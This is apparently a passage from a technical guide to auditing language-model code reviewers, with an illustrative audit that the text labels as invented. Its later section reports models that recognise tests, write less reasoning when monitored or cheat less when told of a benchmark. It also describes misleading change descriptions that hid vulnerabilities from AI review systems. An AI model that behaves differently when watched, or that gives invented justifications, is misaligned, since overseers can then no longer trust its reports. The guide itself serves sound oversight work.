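The method raised reasoning F1, which counts a correct detection with the wrong root cause as a miss, by an average of 13.3%. When the prompt named the type of flaw, a trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 78.90%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score was 76.11%. That is strong for a small model, but the test had only 114 code samples, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With a plain prompt, the best trained model scored 70.97% and Claude scored 74.58%.

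The training also made models more cautious about reporting vulnerabilities. With the plain prompt, one trained model had 92% precision and 58% recall. Ordinary training on worked examples had given the same base model 52% precision and 86% recall. A team that cares most about missed vulnerabilities might prefer the second model.

Neither part of the reward tests faithfulness. A model could recognise a familiar pattern, settle on "vulnerable", and then write a well-connected graph ending in the right root cause. It would get full marks even if the steps had not influenced the verdict. The worked examples may encourage this, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote their reasoning with the known root cause as a guide. Lu and colleagues rejected examples that copied the answer too closely, but DeepSeek-R1 could still have written the remaining ones by working backwards from the answer.

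Faithfulness is easier to test when the model declares which earlier steps each step depends on. If step 3 is marked "from step 2", an auditor can alter step 2 and see whether the model changes step 3 and the verdict, as with any written reasoning. Until someone does this, the label is an untested claim by the model.

### Sound steps that answer the wrong question

Checking each step can miss an error in the choice of steps. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, studied the written reasoning of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on school mathematics problems. In 67.1% of the wrong solutions, every equation was true.

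In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18. The model wrote:

16 × 3 = 48; 48 − 3 = 45; 45 − 4 = 41; 2 × 41 = 82

The arithmetic is right, but nothing in the problem calls for multiplying the eggs laid by the eggs eaten. A detector that looked for false equations, unused numbers and other internal faults did not flag this solution. It flagged 12% of solutions with a wrong plan and 18.3% of correct ones.

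The same can happen in a code review. In the memcached function, a reviewer could correctly reason that strncpy's limit equals the size of the destination, so the copy can't overflow it. But the flaw was that the copy could read past the end of the source.

Hegde therefore treats the written solution as a program and tests it on a changed question. If the price rises to $5, the steps above give 5 × 41 = 205, but the model answered 450. A reviewer can detect this mismatch between the written steps and the model's behaviour without knowing that the right answer is 45.

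When the answer predicted from the written steps matched the model's answer to the changed question, the original solution was correct 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for all solutions tested. Disagreement was weaker evidence. It also occurred for 45.5% of correct solutions, often because this weak model got the changed question wrong. The test also fails if the model makes the same mistake both times, since the written steps then predict its wrong answer.

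Finding doubtful reasoning didn't improve the answers much. When the model retried the problems the detector had flagged, it corrected 12.3% of the wrong answers but made 74.6% of the right ones wrong. By the break-even rule used for user objections, retrying helps only if fewer than about 14% of the flagged answers were already right.

A stronger model would probably have better rates, but a team should measure them before sending doubtful reviews back to the same model. If the team hasn't measured them, a person may be a better choice.

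### A second reviewer who doesn't see the verdict

A second reviewer should receive the item and a specific question, such as "Does anything check these names for duplicates?", but not the first verdict or details about the author. The reviewer can still infer from the question that someone suspects a flaw, so the team should mix in questions about flaws it knows are absent.

Liu and Gao tested something similar by checking each of a tool's claims in a separate call and showing the reviewer which ones the code contradicted. Under false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate on new functions from 54% to 66%. The gain for qwen-plus, from 78% to 84%, could be chance. The method doubles the number of calls, and a checker can reject real problems. As a checker, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of true statements that a function lacked some guarantee.

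Using the same model again may add little. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found no significant benefit from reviewing work in a fresh session (F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original session). It also describes an earlier experiment in which a second round of review by the same model increased false positives by 62%.

A different model is a better choice of reviewer, but its errors aren't fully independent of the first model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which compared 15 open models, found that choosing models from different families reduced the correlation but left a shared blind spot.

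Running the item gives the second reviewer evidence beyond another model's opinion. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested models on code that describes computer chips. Two other models then graded the explanations for 1,309 correct detections, with access to the specification, the buggy and correct versions, and the output of the failing simulation. A person checked every explanation the graders labelled spurious. The explanation named the real defect in 94% of cases, which is much more reassuring than Lu and colleagues' results for vulnerabilities. Weaker reviewers did worse, though. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41%.

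A deployed reviewer has no corrected version to consult, but a failing input from the first reviewer could provide some of the same evidence. The team should also check items that the first reviewer passed. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a clinician judged 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts, because checking only flagged claims would not show how many errors the system had missed.

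### Reasoning that people can check

The layout of an explanation also affects whether people find its mistakes. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 participants GPT-5's solutions to mathematical, factual and logic problems in six formats. All the original solutions were correct, and the researchers planted one error in some of them.

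| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority choice from several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

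The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for finding errors. It led by only 13 votes to 11, but the gap between it and the plain chain of thought in locating errors was large. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% are less certain, since they would correspond to just 2 and 5 mistakes out of 26. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they may have found some errors by comparing formats.

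A plain list of steps is therefore a sensible default for a review that people will read. Lim and colleagues didn't test code reviews or graphs like those of Lu and colleagues. The declared links in those graphs might help a developer trace a conclusion, or they might just add clutter. A team can compare the two formats by planting known errors in explanations of its own code and timing how long its developers take to find them.

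## A complete audit worked through with numbers

In this example, a company uses a language model to review C functions before release. The company, model and results are invented, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence of how often real reviewers fail.

The company suspects that news of a failed scan makes the model too quick to object. An auditor collects 200 functions, each with a flaw that a later patch fixed, and pairs each function with its fixed version. The neutral prompt includes the line "This function is part of the next release". The alarming prompt replaces it with "This function did not pass the pre-merge security checks". Both prompts ask for a verdict and one main reason of up to 60 words. The auditor uses a separate conversation for every function, so the model never sees both versions together.

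### From 90 flags to 130

| | Neutral prompt | Alarming prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions flagged | 90 of 200 (45%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Repaired functions flagged | 60 of 200 (30%) | 96 of 200 (48%) |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| c | 0.33 | −0.17 |

The scan line led the model to flag 40 more flawed functions and 36 more repaired ones. Its ability to tell them apart (d′) hardly changed, while its threshold for objecting (c) fell by half a unit. The auditor can conclude that the line made the model more ready to object, but has no evidence that it improved the model's judgement. Each d′ has a margin of error of about 0.25, so a small improvement is possible.

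The lower threshold could still be reasonable for a reviewer who believed that a failed scan raises the chance of a flaw from about 47% to 52%. The line was uninformative in the audit because the auditor attached it to every function, but nothing in the model's input showed that.

Among the flawed functions, 46 verdicts flipped to "flawed" and 6 flipped back, raising the total flagged from 90 to 130. By McNemar's exact test, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 100 million times. But the test doesn't show that the scan line caused every flip. To estimate how many would have happened without it, the auditor runs the neutral prompt five more times. In an average repeat, the model flags 16 of the 110 flawed functions it cleared the first time. The scan line therefore explains about 30 of the 46 flips, but the counts don't identify which ones.

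### Grading the 46 explanations

Two graders use the five-grade rubric to compare each explanation with the known flaw, without seeing which prompt produced the explanation. They find no partial explanations.

| Grade | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Names the real flaw | 12 |
| Names another real flaw | 4 |
| Vague | 10 |
| Names a flaw that does not exist | 20 |

All 46 verdicts are correct, but at least 20 of the explanations are wrong. The grades don't show whether those 20 are sincere mistakes or invented justifications.

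Twelve explanations name the real flaw. To test whether the model detected it, the auditor checks what the model wrote about the repaired twins under the same alarming prompt. In five cases it made the same complaint. For example, it objected that nothing checks the length of a name, although the patch had added that check. These five detections are unsupported but not disproved, because the model may have recognised the flaw and then missed the repair.

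Such repeated complaints are common in practice. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, four models reviewed 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a version that used memory after releasing it and a patched version. Each model flagged both versions in between 33% and 58% of pairs. Models also made the same reasoning mistakes about both versions.

In the other seven cases, the model cleared the repaired twin. These are supported detections, because the model named the real flaw and stopped objecting once it was fixed. They make up 15% of the 46 flips, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 28% using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

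In three of the seven cases, at least one neutral repeat also flagged the function and named the real flaw, so the model could find these flaws without the scan line. That leaves four detections to credit to the context, or 9% of the flips (about 3% to 20%).

Even four may be an overestimate. If the model finds a flaw one time in five under the neutral prompt, five repeats will all miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The scan line may also have made the model miss some flaws, so the auditor should grade the neutral explanations for the six verdicts that flipped back. If two of those explanations had named the real flaw and passed the twin check, the net gain would be only two.

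Finally, five of the 46 explanations (11%) mention the failed scan. If the scan line caused about 30 of the flips, the corrected disclosure rate is at most 5/30, or 17%. Disclosure was therefore rare, but the auditor can't call any one of the other 41 explanations unfaithful without knowing that the scan line flipped its verdict.

### Choosing the follow-up tests

The results so far don't show what caused the 39 flips without a supported detection. The scan line may have lowered the model's threshold or made it misread the code, and some verdicts would have changed anyway. Each case needs a different test. If the auditor has the model's weights, most of these tests can use patching, which copies activations from one run into another.

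| Group | Without the weights | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 supported detections that the neutral repeats missed | Run both versions of the function 50 times under both prompts | Patch the flawed line, to see whether the scan line changed how the model read it |
| 3 supported detections that the neutral repeats also made | Compare how often each prompt leads to the real flaw over 50 runs | Not needed to show that the model can find the flaw |
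| 5 that repeated the complaint about the twin | Give the added check a more obvious name and see whether the complaint stops | Patch the repaired line into the flawed run, to see whether the difference affects the verdict |
| 4 that named another real flaw | Repair that flaw as well and ask again | Patch the line that contains it |
| 10 vague explanations | Ask for a line number and an input that makes the code fail | Patch the scan line and the flawed line separately and compare the effects |
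| 20 that named a non-existent flaw | Rewrite the code that the complaint cites so that the complaint can't apply | Patch the scan line while holding the cited line at its alarming-run values |
| 6 flips back | Grade the explanations from the neutral prompt | Patch the scan line |

The test for the 20 false complaints is the most informative, since they are the largest group. It helps separate sincere mistakes from invented justifications, as does the rewrite proposed earlier for the dangling-pointer complaint.

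For the vague explanations, asking for a failing input creates a new prompt. A good answer would show that the model can find the flaw when asked for details, but not that the flaw produced the original verdict.

Running two versions of each function under two prompts, 50 times each, takes 200 calls per function, or 9,200 for all 46. Drawing five or ten functions at random from the larger groups would take fewer calls. The auditor shouldn't pick the functions with the most absurd explanations, because those explanations may have a different cause from the rest.

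### From results to a conclusion

| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Verdicts change no more than between neutral repeats | No effect of this context detected at this sample size |
| Recall and false positives rise, and d′ stays about the same | The context made the model readier to object |
| d′ clearly rises, and the model names more real flaws without repeating the complaint about the twins | The context helped the model detect flaws |
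| The explanation names the real flaw, and the verdict depends on the flaw under both prompts | Genuine detection |
| The explanation names the real flaw, but the verdict depends on the context and not on the flaw | Right for the wrong reasons, with a true reason added afterwards |
| The explanation names a non-existent flaw, and changing the cited code removes the objection | Sincere mistake |
| The explanation names a non-existent flaw, and only removing the context removes the objection | Probably an invented justification |
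| Repeated runs show that the context changes the verdict, and the explanation omits it | Undisclosed influence, whether or not the explanation is correct |
| The intervals are too wide, the graders disagree, the tests conflict or nobody has run them | Undetermined |

More than one row can apply to the same verdict. A genuine detection can also involve an undisclosed influence, for example.

For the invented reviewer, the second row describes the overall result. The basis of 39 of the 46 flips is unknown until the auditor runs the follow-up tests, but the explanations for 20 of those 39 are already known to be wrong.

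### How firm the figures are

The main conclusions about explanations rest on the 46 flips among the 200 pairs. With 20 pairs, the same rates would produce about five flips and probably no more than one supported detection. Finding no supported detections in five flips would be compatible with a true rate as high as 52%. Halving the width of the 8% to 28% interval would take about four times as many flips, or about 800 pairs. The interval also assumes that the flips are independent, which they may not be if many of the functions come from one project.

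Repeated runs matter most when the effect is small. Shahriar and colleagues found an average standard deviation of 3.33 percentage points between identical runs. The invented 20-point rise in recall is far larger than that, but a four-point rise would need several runs to confirm.

Grading errors could also change the count. The GPT-5 grader used by Lu and colleagues was wrong in 9% of its rejections and 1.5% of its acceptances. At those rates, about three of the 34 explanations that missed the top grade would deserve it, raising the number with that grade from 12 to 15. If all three also passed the twin check, there would be 10 supported detections instead of seven, or 22% of the flips.

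A second grader helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* describes a function that releases a cache entry's memory and then writes the entry's name to a log. The reviewing model correctly reported a use of released memory, but it relied on an out-of-date comment and attributed the bug to an earlier line, where the entry was still intact. The model that judged the explanation relied on the same comment and missed the error.

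Planting errors is a good way to test a grader. When the same researchers altered sound reasoning records, GPT-4.1 detected only 10% to 44% of errors such as a dropped step, depending on the type of vulnerability. Mistral Large detected at least 94%, but it raised false alarms on up to 26% of records when checking whether each step referred to a declared path through the program. In the invented audit, the auditor could take some explanations that name the real flaw, change an essential detail in each (such as which variable goes unchecked), and mix them in with the 46. The share of altered explanations that the graders wrongly accept would show how much to trust the count of 12.

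Four explanations name another real flaw, which the patch may not have fixed. If so, the "repaired" twin is still flawed, and flagging it is correct. The twin check wouldn't work for such a flaw either, since repeating the complaint would be correct. An expert has to confirm the second flaw, because otherwise any false alarm could be excused by naming a new one.

Suppose all four twins still contain the second flaw and the model flagged them only under the alarming prompt. Without these four pairs, d′ stays at 0.40 and 0.44, so the overall conclusion stands. With many hidden flaws, the audit could badly overstate the false positive rate, so it is sensible to report the results with and without such pairs.

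### A model that suspects a test

A model may behave differently when a task looks like an audit. It might ignore a planted scan result, search the code more carefully or disclose more in its explanation. Any of these would make the audit a poor guide to ordinary reviews.

This concern is realistic with current models. In one of the pre-release tests behind *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they learn they are being monitored, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news story about the institute's findings. An auditor who announces the audit may therefore get less reasoning to examine.

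A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2's internal activity judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

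An auditor can look for an effect by telling the model about the test. In a quick experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and concerns cheating rather than reviewing, but the method is easy to copy.

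The auditor of the invented reviewer could add a similar line disclosing the audit to half the runs under each prompt. If the scan line had less effect in those runs, the 20-point rise might also understate its effect in ordinary use, where there are fewer signs of a test. If the effect stayed the same, the model's behavior might not depend on whether it is being tested, or the model might already have been treating the runs without the extra line as tests.

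It is better to avoid suspicion by sending recent functions through the company's usual review system and copying the format of its real scan messages. Crude wording alone can distort the result. Liu and Gao describe an attack by Alexopoulos and colleagues that used misleading descriptions of code changes. Blunt templates could backfire by raising suspicion, but repeatedly refined descriptions hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from working review systems.

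### What an audit report must state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the audit and to disagree with its conclusions. The report should therefore state:

- the model's exact version and settings, the dates of the runs, and the full text of every prompt, with separate results for each wording of the context
- where the items came from, how the auditor established the real flaws, and how many pairs were left out and why
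- the number of flawed and repaired items flagged under each prompt, with d′, c and their margins of error
- verdict flips in both directions, and how many verdicts changed between repeated neutral runs
- the rubric, the number of explanations in each grade, what the graders could see, and how often they disagreed or accepted a planted error
- how often the model repeated its complaint about the repaired twin, and how often neutral repeats found the same flaw
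- how many explanations mentioned the context, what counted as a mention, and whether the graders read the chain of thought or only the final answer
- which follow-up tests the auditor planned before seeing the results, which came later, and which nobody ran
- any sign that the model suspected a test, and what the auditor did to check whether this mattered
- the conclusion for each group of flips, including how many remain undetermined
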